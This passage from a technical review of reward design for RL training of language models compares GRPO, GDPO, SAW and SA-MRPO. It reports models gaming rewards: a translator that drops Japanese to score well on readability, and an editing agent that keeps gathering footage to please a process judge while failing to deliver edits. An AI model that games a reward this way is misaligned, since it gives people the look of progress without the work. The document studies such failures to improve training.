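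Their second task was a single problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, to find how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter language model acted as a PRM and checked each finished solution for five milestones, such as finding how $x$ and $y$ are related and subtracting the pair that two cases share. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct final answer brought the total to 1.

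Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with the milestones. Clay and colleagues chose rising milestone values because equal ones might let the policy settle at a "good enough" score after three steps. They also deducted points for repeating early steps to collect credit. They report no run with equal values, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rising values mattered.

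Partial credit worked where the behaviour's starting rate was 0.48% or 3.9%, and failed wherever the measured rate was zero. These results support a narrower claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. In one of the failures, they had first trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer. With the milestone reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, the maximum for a solution with the wrong answer, but its success rate stayed at zero.

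A reward that varies within many groups can still steer training in an unhelpful direction. Bansal and colleagues trained their query-rewriting model on a graded reward based on retrieval alone. The rewritten queries put a passage with the answer among the top three results for 71.94% of questions, versus 71.91% for the original questions. Adding scores based on expert criteria to the reward raised the figure to 74.00%, although the share of groups with varying rewards barely changed.

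### Why a middling output can attract probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that partial credit can delay full success even when the fully correct output earns the highest reward. Their analysis uses a softmax policy, which gives each output $y$ a number $z_y$, called a logit, and makes its probability proportional to $e^{z_y}$. In the simplest case, every output has its own independent logit. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of an output and $V = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$ the average reward. Differentiating $V$ gives the rate at which each logit changes during training:

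$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big] = \pi(y)\,A(y).$$

An output's logit grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common output with a small advantage can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare output with a large advantage.

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs. A bad one earns 0, a partly right one earns 0.5 and a fully right one earns 1. With the probabilities in the table below, the average reward is $0.69 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.355$. The last two columns give the first update before scaling by a small step size.

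| Output | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.30 | −0.355 | −0.1065 | −0.0431 |
| Partly right | 0.69 | +0.145 | +0.1001 | +0.0434 |
| Fully right | 0.01 | +0.645 | +0.0065 | −0.0003 |

The fully right output becomes less likely even though it has by far the largest advantage. Its logit rises, but the logit of the partly right output rises fifteen times as fast, and the probabilities must sum to one. The idealised update behind the covariance law would make the fully right output more likely, because it changes each logit in proportion to the output's advantage, without the extra factor of $\pi(y)$.

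If the partly right output gets no reward instead, the average reward drops to 0.01. The logit of the fully right output then rises by 0.0099, the other two logits fall, and the fully right output's probability grows by 0.00015.

The effect of that first update builds up. With exact gradients and partial credit, the share of fully correct outputs falls from 1% to about 0.3% before it recovers. It reaches 50% after about 700 units of time, compared with about 70 under the all-or-nothing reward. Halving the initial share roughly doubles this time under the all-or-nothing reward and quadruples it under partial credit.

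If the fully correct output is very rare, a policy that starts with mostly bad outputs follows the same path once partly correct outputs outnumber bad ones.

In the example, reward variance starts higher under partial credit (0.056) than under the all-or-nothing reward (0.0099), so low initial variance doesn't explain the delay. By the time fully right outputs are rarest, 99% of outputs are partly right, the variance under partial credit has fallen to 0.0024, and entropy over the three outputs has dropped from 0.66 to 0.06. The stall resembles ray interference, except that the competition is between outputs for the same prompt.

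Shang and colleagues prove a general version for a policy with one best output, one middling output and any number of bad ones. If the best output is rare enough compared with the middling one, rewarding the middling output can delay learning arbitrarily long. Their bounds imply that the delay grows at least as fast as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial probability of the best output. Without the middling reward, learning takes at most a time proportional to $\pi_0^{-1}$. These exponents are close, so the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only slowly, although the actual ratio can grow faster, as it does in the three-output example.

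Another simulation used a policy with five outputs and rewards of 1 for the best, 0.8 for a middling one and −1 for the other three. The middling output started at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy first concentrated on the middling output and stalled there. The stall lasted longest when the best output started at 5%. When the middling output also earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Runs with sampled gradients showed the same pattern.

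### Teaching two constraints at once

To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues added the same two writing instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. A program could check whether a response followed each instruction. Under partial credit, each satisfied constraint earned 0.5. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response earned 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 updates and compared the two rewards on pairs such as these:

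| Model | Pair with one much easier constraint | Pair with similar starting rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Use at least five pronouns; begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | Start with a verb; use at least five pronouns |
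| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | Use at least five pronouns; make each sentence exactly five words longer than the one before | Nest quotations three levels deep; use no word more than ten times |

For the pairs in the middle column, models trained with partial credit learned only the easier constraint, while models trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. For the pairs on the right, both rewards tended to work well. Partial credit therefore hurt when the model was already much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other.

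The all-or-nothing reward was less reliable than this comparison suggests. In the Qwen3-1.7B setting, the policy learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even repeating a run with the same random seed could change the result, because GPU computations are not perfectly repeatable. The policy still had to sample enough full successes early on, even with the 96 responses that Shang and colleagues drew for each of 16 prompts per update.

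Unequal starting rates don't always cause a stall. Shang and colleagues report two more pairs of constraints for Qwen3-1.7B in which one constraint was much easier at the start. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required a response that starts with a verb and counts from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of seven. With partial credit, the model learned both constraints in each pair. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in only one of the pairs.

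They selected pairs that showed representative behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often partial credit causes a stall in practice.

### When partial success leads to full success

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of partial credit depends on what partly right outputs have in common with fully right ones. Partial credit helps when partly right outputs are steps toward full success and the policy almost never samples full success itself, as when a model learns to factor the AIME equation, which is part of solving it. It hurts when those outputs come from a separate, much more likely habit, such as starting ordinary prose with a verb, which brings the model no closer to writing words in alphabetical order.

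The full logit equation of Shang and colleagues includes this distinction because it accounts for how reinforcing one output changes the logits of others. Suppose that, in the three-output example, any update to the logit of the partly right or fully right output moves the other's logit by half as much. The first update then raises the probability of the fully right output by 0.00017 with partial credit and by 0.00009 with the all-or-nothing reward. Without this sharing, partial credit lowered that probability by 0.0003 and the all-or-nothing reward raised it by 0.00015, so similarity between the outputs changes which reward works better.

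Shang and colleagues prove related results. If the outputs are similar, a middling reward need not keep the policy from reaching the best one. If they are extremely similar, the policy may need that reward to get there. If training toward one output works against another, the middling reward can keep the policy from ever reaching the best output.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found both the benefit and the stall in one task. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write small programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, in a programming language invented for the study. Before training, the model failed to solve any of the problems even with 128 attempts at each. Three ways of training it gave very different results:

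| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for passing every test | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rose for about 100 updates, then levelled off with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then only for passing every test | Under 1% for about 450 updates after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Training with partial credit brought the policy to a point where it could find full solutions, but more training on the same reward did not get it to produce them. This fits the idea that a partial reward can help at first and later hold the policy back. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be accepted, but has none of the logic needed to pass the others. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the model settled on programs like this, so the cause of the plateau is uncertain.

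On a harder family of the same puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, but no program passed every test. Sun and colleagues also found that starting with partial credit made learning faster and smoother when full success was rare but not absent. Partial credit can therefore help a model that already succeeds occasionally, but it is not guaranteed to help one that starts with no full successes.

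Some partial rewards reinforce a step that is necessary for success but easy to complete without succeeding. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A correct program has to clear all the earlier stages, so these rewards can help a model whose programs usually crash. But they could delay a stronger model whose programs mostly print something, because a program that prints the wrong answer already earns 0.6.

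This reading has strong support in the softmax model, where the similarity between outputs is explicit and its effect can be calculated. The evidence from language models is weaker. Clay and colleagues studied one quotation and one mathematics problem, Shang and colleagues studied selected pairs of constraints, and no model had more than eight billion parameters. Neither group measured how reinforcing a partly right response changed the probability of a fully right one. Researchers could test this directly by briefly training a model on its partly right responses and checking whether known correct responses become more likely.

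## How does combining rewards decide which one leads?

How strongly partial credit steers a policy also depends on how training combines it with the other rewards. The usual method multiplies each reward by a weight, adds up the results and applies GRPO to the total. For rollout $i$ with rewards $r_{k,i}$ and weights $w_k$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \mu_k)}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

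where $\mu_k$ is the group's mean for reward $k$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. All the rewards share one denominator, so their relative influence depends on the numerator, where each reward counts by its weight times its distance from the group mean. A reward that is the same for every rollout drops out, however large its weight.

Suppose the ten-call agent earns one point for each valid call and three points for solving the task.

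| Rollout | Valid calls | Task solved | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | No | 9 | +1.17 |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | 8 | +0.65 |
| 3 | 6 | No | 6 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 4 | −1.43 |

The first rollout failed, yet it gets a larger advantage than the only successful one. This follows from the weights, which make a solved task worth three valid calls, but a designer who chose them because solving the task matters most would not expect this ranking. Across the four rollouts, the advantage correlates more strongly with valid calls (0.77) than with success (0.38).

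*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for these correlations. Each correlation is the reward's covariance with the combined score, as in the covariance law, divided by the product of their standard deviations. When the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma_{\text{total}}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ after weighting and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the combined score, so the reward with the largest weighted standard deviation leads.

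Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One English sentence that it returned as a "translation" scored 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised the two rewards separately, the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

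Noise can also give a reward a wide spread. In another of their experiments, a policy chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured the same underlying value with very different amounts of noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though they gave better information.

### When every rollout fails, the weight cancels

Lowering the weight of a stepwise reward does not keep it from leading when every rollout in a group fails. The outcome reward is then the same for every rollout, so the total varies only through the stepwise reward. The weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized advantage and cancels, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1.

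*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies dense prediction rewards for language-model agents, states the condition for the dense reward to lead. Its weighted spread must be much larger than both the spread of everything else in the total and the small constant that prevents division by zero. That constant is $10^{-6}$ by default in the software the paper used, so even a tiny spread can be much larger than it.

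In the ten-step task at $p = 0.5$, the weight on the stepwise reward therefore has no effect in the 99.2% of groups that contain no success. It matters only in groups with both successes and failures. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation in these groups changes the size of the update but preserves the relative weights of the rewards.

### Normalising each reward separately

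Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, the method that *GDPO* introduces, reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is now the standard deviation of the unweighted reward. A second normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards.

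An example with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards is enough to show the difference. The table uses the sample standard deviation, as the paper does, but leaves out the batch step.

| Rewards of rollout 1 | Rewards of rollout 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
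| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The totals in the second row are twice as far apart as those in the first, but their standard deviation is also twice as large, and GRPO removes the difference when it divides by it. GDPO gives the second rollout 0.71 for each reward it earns, so an output that satisfies both requirements gets twice the reinforcement of one that satisfies a single requirement.

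The last row shows a limit of GDPO. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* describes an accurate but long response and a short but wrong one that GRPO scores identically. With equal weights, GDPO also scores them identically if they are the only two in the group. In larger groups, their GDPO advantages differ by $1/\sigma_1 - 1/\sigma_2$, so GDPO separates them only when the two rewards have different spreads. The paper also cites three rollouts whose two rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as a case that GDPO resolves. The separate advantages are non-zero, but they are opposites and cancel when added.

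GDPO also changes what a weight means. Let $J_k$ be the average of reward $k$ for a given prompt. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that if the means and standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO follows the gradient of $\sum_k (w_k/\sigma_k) J_k$, whereas adding the rewards first follows the gradient of $\sum_k w_k J_k$. A weight therefore sets how many points of one reward are worth a point of another under GRPO, but how many standard deviations of one are worth a standard deviation of another under GDPO. In the ten-call example, GDPO with equal weights gives the successful rollout +1.20 and the failure with nine valid calls +1.03, so the success now ranks first.

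### What GDPO gains in practice

*GDPO* trained two Qwen2.5 models on tool calling for 100 updates with four rollouts per prompt, using the format and correctness scores described earlier. The table gives their results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
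| | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GRPO raises accuracy by seven to twelve percentage points, and GDPO adds about two or three more. It is harder to explain why the model completely fails to learn the format without the division, since the division doesn't change the relative weights within a group. One plausible reason is that the division changes how much each group counts. Without it, groups where correctness varies by several points produce far larger updates than groups where only the one-point format score varies.

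In the paper's mathematics experiments, three models trained with a reward of one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
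| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

Both methods made the models' answers much shorter but less accurate on these problems, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO did. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. The paper doesn't state how many training runs these figures are based on.

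Normalising the rewards separately did not stop the easy one from leading. With both methods, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 updates while correctness fell, though GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness. Lowering the weight on length did not reliably help either. For the 7B model, reducing it from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of long responses, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the limit.

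The coding experiments combined that conditional length reward with the share of tests passed. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Adding a third reward for programs that run without errors reduced the difference to at most 0.7 points, though GDPO still produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong responses.

### A nearly saturated reward regains its influence

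Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation creates a new problem when a reward is nearly saturated. The remaining differences between rollouts may be small and accidental, but the division scales them up to the size of any other reward's differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four rollouts, and the numbers below follow the pattern of that example.

| Rollout | Nearly saturated reward | Hard reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
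|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +1.71 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.34 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.58 |

Only the first rollout makes any progress on the hard reward, and GRPO ranks it first by a wide margin. GDPO ranks the second rollout first because it turns the first rollout's shortfall of 0.05 on the easy reward into −1.41, which almost cancels the +1.73 that the first rollout earns on the hard reward.

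Such noise can also affect GRPO. If the first rollout earned only 0.04 on the hard reward and the easy reward varied by 0.03 either way, the two deviations would cancel, and GRPO would give that rollout an advantage of zero. But this happens with GRPO only when the hard signal is as small as the noise, while with GDPO it can happen however large the hard signal is.

The problem arises mostly with graded rewards. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four rollouts, a pass-or-fail reward either doesn't vary or has a sample standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58, so dividing by the standard deviation changes little. If 99% of outputs pass a format check, about 96% of groups of four contain no failure, and the check contributes nothing to them. Larger groups leave more room for distortion. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are well formatted and four are correct, including the badly formatted one.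 GDPO gives the badly formatted rollout an advantage of −1.65 and the well-formatted wrong answers −0.62, whereas GRPO gives all five −0.77.

A pass-or-fail reward has the same standard deviation at a success rate of 1% as at 99%, so the standard deviation alone doesn't show whether the policy rarely earns a reward or has nearly mastered it. GDPO therefore increases the influence of both kinds of reward. To favour the rarely earned one, a method also has to use the average reward.

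### Weighting by variation or by headroom

The method that He and colleagues propose, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

It recomputes these weights for each batch. With GRPO, it multiplies each reward by its weight before adding the rewards together. With GDPO, it multiplies each normalised advantage by its weight and by the number of rewards.

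Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead measure headroom, the part of the reward's range that the policy has yet to gain. Their method, SA-MRPO, replaces each weight in GDPO with

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}},$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the batch average and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is GDPO. Neither SAW nor SA-MRPO measures how the rewards covary, as CTWA does.

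Both methods put the four rollouts in the previous table back in the right order when those rollouts are treated as the whole batch. The advantages are again the values before the final batch normalisation.

| Method | Weight of the saturated reward | Weight of the hard reward | Advantage of rollout 1 | Advantage of rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1 | 1 | +0.32 | +0.84 |
| GDPO with SAW | 0.04 | 1.96 | +3.33 | −1.07 |
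| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.90 | +1.49 | −0.45 |

Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which a rollout's advantage changes sign. Suppose a rollout is above average on the more saturated reward and below average on the other. Let $\chi$ be the weighted size of its first advantage divided by that of its second, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the two headrooms. If $\chi > 1$, the sign changes at

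$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln (b_2/b_1)} .$$

For rollout 2, $\chi = 1.41/0.58 \approx 2.45$ and the headrooms are 0.05 and 0.90, so any exponent above 0.31 makes its advantage negative.

The two formulas give the same relative weights when comparing rewards at opposite extremes, but differ when one reward is in the middle. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $q$, the coefficient of variation used by SAW is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, and the headroom used by SA-MRPO is $1-q$. With $\gamma = 1$, both methods give a reward with a 1% success rate 99 times the weight of one at 99%. Compared with a reward at 50%, the 1% reward gets about ten times the weight under SAW but only about twice the weight under SA-MRPO.

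Neither formula helps if no rollout in the batch earns the hard reward. That reward's mean and standard deviation are then both zero, and SAW gives it no weight. SA-MRPO gives it full weight, but the weight multiplies advantages of zero. The final batch normalisation then scales the remaining easy reward back up to full size.

### How much the reweighting gains

He and colleagues tested SAW on the same kind of tool-calling task as *GDPO*, but used a newer version of the benchmark. They averaged results over four evaluation runs and don't say how many training runs they did.

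| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO with SAW (%) | GDPO (%) | GDPO with SAW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |

The gains range from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points, and without repeated training runs we can't tell them from chance. For the larger model, GDPO alone scored below GRPO, the reverse of the original paper's result. On summarising Reddit posts, SAW raised a combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a competing method that computes a gradient for each reward added about 160% to 190%.

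In the main mathematics results, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. These covered five benchmarks in each of three settings, with one training run per configuration. The average gain within each setting was between one and two points. On coding, SA-MRPO's pass rate was 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, but crashes were more common on two of those three. On the fourth, TACO, both its pass rate and its crash rate were worse.

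In a further comparison with repeated runs, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using rewards for correctness and short answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Training runs | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 3 | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
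| GDPO with SAW | 3 | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 2 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

Both forms of reweighting clearly improve on GDPO's accuracy by giving up some of the length reward. The gap between SAW and SA-MRPO is too small to tell which is better from two or three runs. On a separate set of problems, with three runs each, SA-MRPO's lead was clearer, at 53.3% correct against 51.0%, with standard deviations below one point.

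Headroom is also only an estimate of what the policy can still learn. If a checker wrongly rejects 30% of good outputs, the reward can never approach its maximum, and SA-MRPO will keep weighting it as if the policy could still improve. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed 30% of responses. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with SA-MRPO at $\gamma = 0.75$, 2.3 with SAW and 5.9 with GDPO, compared with gains of about 10 to 12 points from training on clean rewards. Each figure comes from a single corrupted run. The errors inflated the measured headroom, but in these runs they did not make headroom weighting worse than fixed weights.

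### Correctness can be the easy reward

In He and colleagues' tool-calling run, which used ordinary GRPO with equal weights, the correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 25 to 30 updates. The format reward stayed near zero during that time and climbed only afterwards, contrary to the usual assumption that models learn format first.

The scoring rules help explain why correctness led at first. The correctness score has a range of six points and gives partial credit for matching tool names, parameter names and values. The format score has a range of one point, which the model earns only if every required field appears in the right order. In *GDPO*'s experiments, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format in fewer than 5% of its benchmark responses. Correctness scores therefore varied more at first, and in GRPO the reward that varies more takes the lead.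 *Synthesize and Reward* found the opposite order with a validity score that gave partial credit.

Applied to this run, SAW moved weight from correctness to format, so format levelled off earlier. The rule favours whichever reward still varies most relative to its mean, even if the designer cares more about another, though the designer can also multiply in fixed priorities. The coefficient of variation also depends on where the scale starts. He et al. had to add a constant to the correctness score to make it positive, which lowers its coefficient and therefore its weight.

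Before training, a designer can find out which reward is easy by sampling groups from the starting model and recording each reward's average and its spread within groups, which is more reliable than judging by the rewards' names.

### Adding step rewards before or after normalisation

The choice between normalising rewards before or after combining them also arises when one reward arrives at every step and the other at the end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train an agent together with a PRM that learns from pairs of better and worse episodes. The reward for an action is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the PRM to its probability under the previous policy. Their method, iStar, first normalises the outcome rewards over the group of episodes and the step rewards over all the steps in the group.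 It then adds a weighted step advantage to the outcome advantage, as Zhao and colleagues did for their video-editing agent.

The weight on the step advantage then keeps the same meaning even if the raw scale of the step rewards changes as the PRM learns. Liu and colleagues compared this with adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. Each figure is the success rate from one training run.

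| Training | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards added before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Step rewards added afterwards (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The full iStar method averaged 86.5% on WebShop over three runs, against 77.4% for the outcome reward alone, but the advantage of adding the step and outcome terms after normalising them was measured in only one run. Merging the step rewards into the episode's total also removes the information about which step earned them, so some of the gain may come from crediting individual steps and some from the separate normalisation.

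Liu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that step credit should depend on final success. Adding the step and episode advantages creates only a loose dependence. In a failed episode, a step with a high enough step advantage still gets a positive total. If every episode in the group fails, the episode term is zero and the step term alone determines the update.

### Five rewards that move together

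Separate normalisation can also weaken the reward that matters most. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes four attempts to use it for a search agent. The agent's reward had five dimensions: the answer's overlap with the correct one, its support in the retrieved text, the cost of searching, redundant searches and a penalty on actions. Verma's method is an independent version that shares the initials GDPO.

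None of the four variants beat a single combined reward in which credit for good search behaviour depended on the answer's correctness. The first failed, the second became unstable, the third ran out of memory at about update 213 without learning anything, and the fourth showed no learning by about update 250.

Verma attributes this to correlation between the dimensions. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to find better support for its answers but also spends more, so normalising each dimension separately produces gradients that partly cancel. This explanation fits cost, which conflicts with answer quality, better than it fits the supporting-text reward, because two rewards that rise together reinforce each other when added. Olaleye and colleagues show that the variation such rewards share counts once for each reward. In their tool-calling runs, terms shared between rewards made up 34%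 of the variance of the normalised sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

Dilution is a simpler explanation for the weak correctness signal. Ichihara and colleagues prove that if $K$ rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the final advantage. With five rewards, each correlation is about 0.45, and correctness has no more influence than the penalty on redundant searches. The four variants were run only once each, and one ran out of memory, so the results can't distinguish dilution from correlation among the rewards or from implementation faults.

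Removing the correlation between rewards risks giving one of them a negative weight. Olaleye and colleagues transformed the normalised rewards to make them uncorrelated before adding them. With three rewards, this raised the average training reward by 3.8% over GDPO across seven runs, but accuracy on new problems didn't improve. In a mathematics task where the format and correctness rewards were nearly identical, the transformation gave format a negative weight, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

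## What do training curves show?

Olaleye and colleagues could see the format reward fall because they tracked it separately from correctness. A single curve for the combined reward could easily have hidden the fall. In their film-editing study, Zhao and colleagues track the process and outcome rewards separately and include a run trained on the outcome alone. Their study is therefore a fairly direct test of whether stepwise rewards lead early and then hold back progress on the sequence-level goal.

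### Editing without finishing

The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their trailers. Each task covers one of four stages in cutting a short stretch of trailer. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 of these tasks for 50 updates and tested it on the other 81, which come from six films not used in training.

| Task type | What the model delivers | Outcome score | Average turns before training |
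|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | The shots that belong in the stretch | Overlap with the real trailer's shots | 22.3 |
| Narrative Sequencing | An order for shuffled shots | Agreement with the real order | 15.3 |
| Rough Cut | Start and end points for each shot | 40% timing check, 60% judge's opinion | 21.8 |
| Fine Cut | Dialogue, music and transitions for a fixed picture edit | Judge's opinion only | 87.2 |

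A turn is one request to the model and can include several tool calls. An attempt ends when the model gives a final response or reaches 100 turns, its context limit or its output limit.

The process reward on all four task types is based on Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgment. The judge reads the transcript ten turns at a time and scores each turn +1, 0 or −1, and training uses the average of three such scores. A turn gets +1 for new information that the tool results support, a verified correction or a substantive edit. Routine file operations and honest status updates get 0. Errors and false claims of having checked something get −1. Repetition can also get −1, but only if the model runs the same shell command for three turns in a row, gets the same output and is clearly redoing finished work. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the finished edits.

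The next table gives the scores on the test tasks. The process weight $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 throughout the fixed run and fell to zero partway through the decayed run.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
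| Outcome and process, decayed weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

On Content Selection, the fixed weight made the model worse than it was before training. It scored 0.482, about the same as selecting every available shot (0.478).

With the fixed weight, the process reward rose throughout training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward on training tasks averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 in the outcome-only run.

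| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Decayed weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

The fixed-weight model looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and more often wrote that it was reconsidering something, all of which the judge rewards. But it often kept gathering evidence until it hit a limit, without committing to a result, and a missing or invalid file earns an outcome score of zero.

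Gao and colleagues' model could raise its total reward by adding steps. Extra turns don't accumulate reward in the same way here, because training compares each turn's score only with scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task. The scoring rules could still discourage finishing. Suppose that at turn 30, four of eight attempts inspect new footage and earn +1, while the other four announce they are done and earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.53, so after weighting, the process term adds 0.47 to the advantage of continuing and subtracts 0.47 from that of finishing. This explanation is an inference from the rules, and a breakdown of the scores for final turns could test it.

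### A reward can do damage without supplying most of the update

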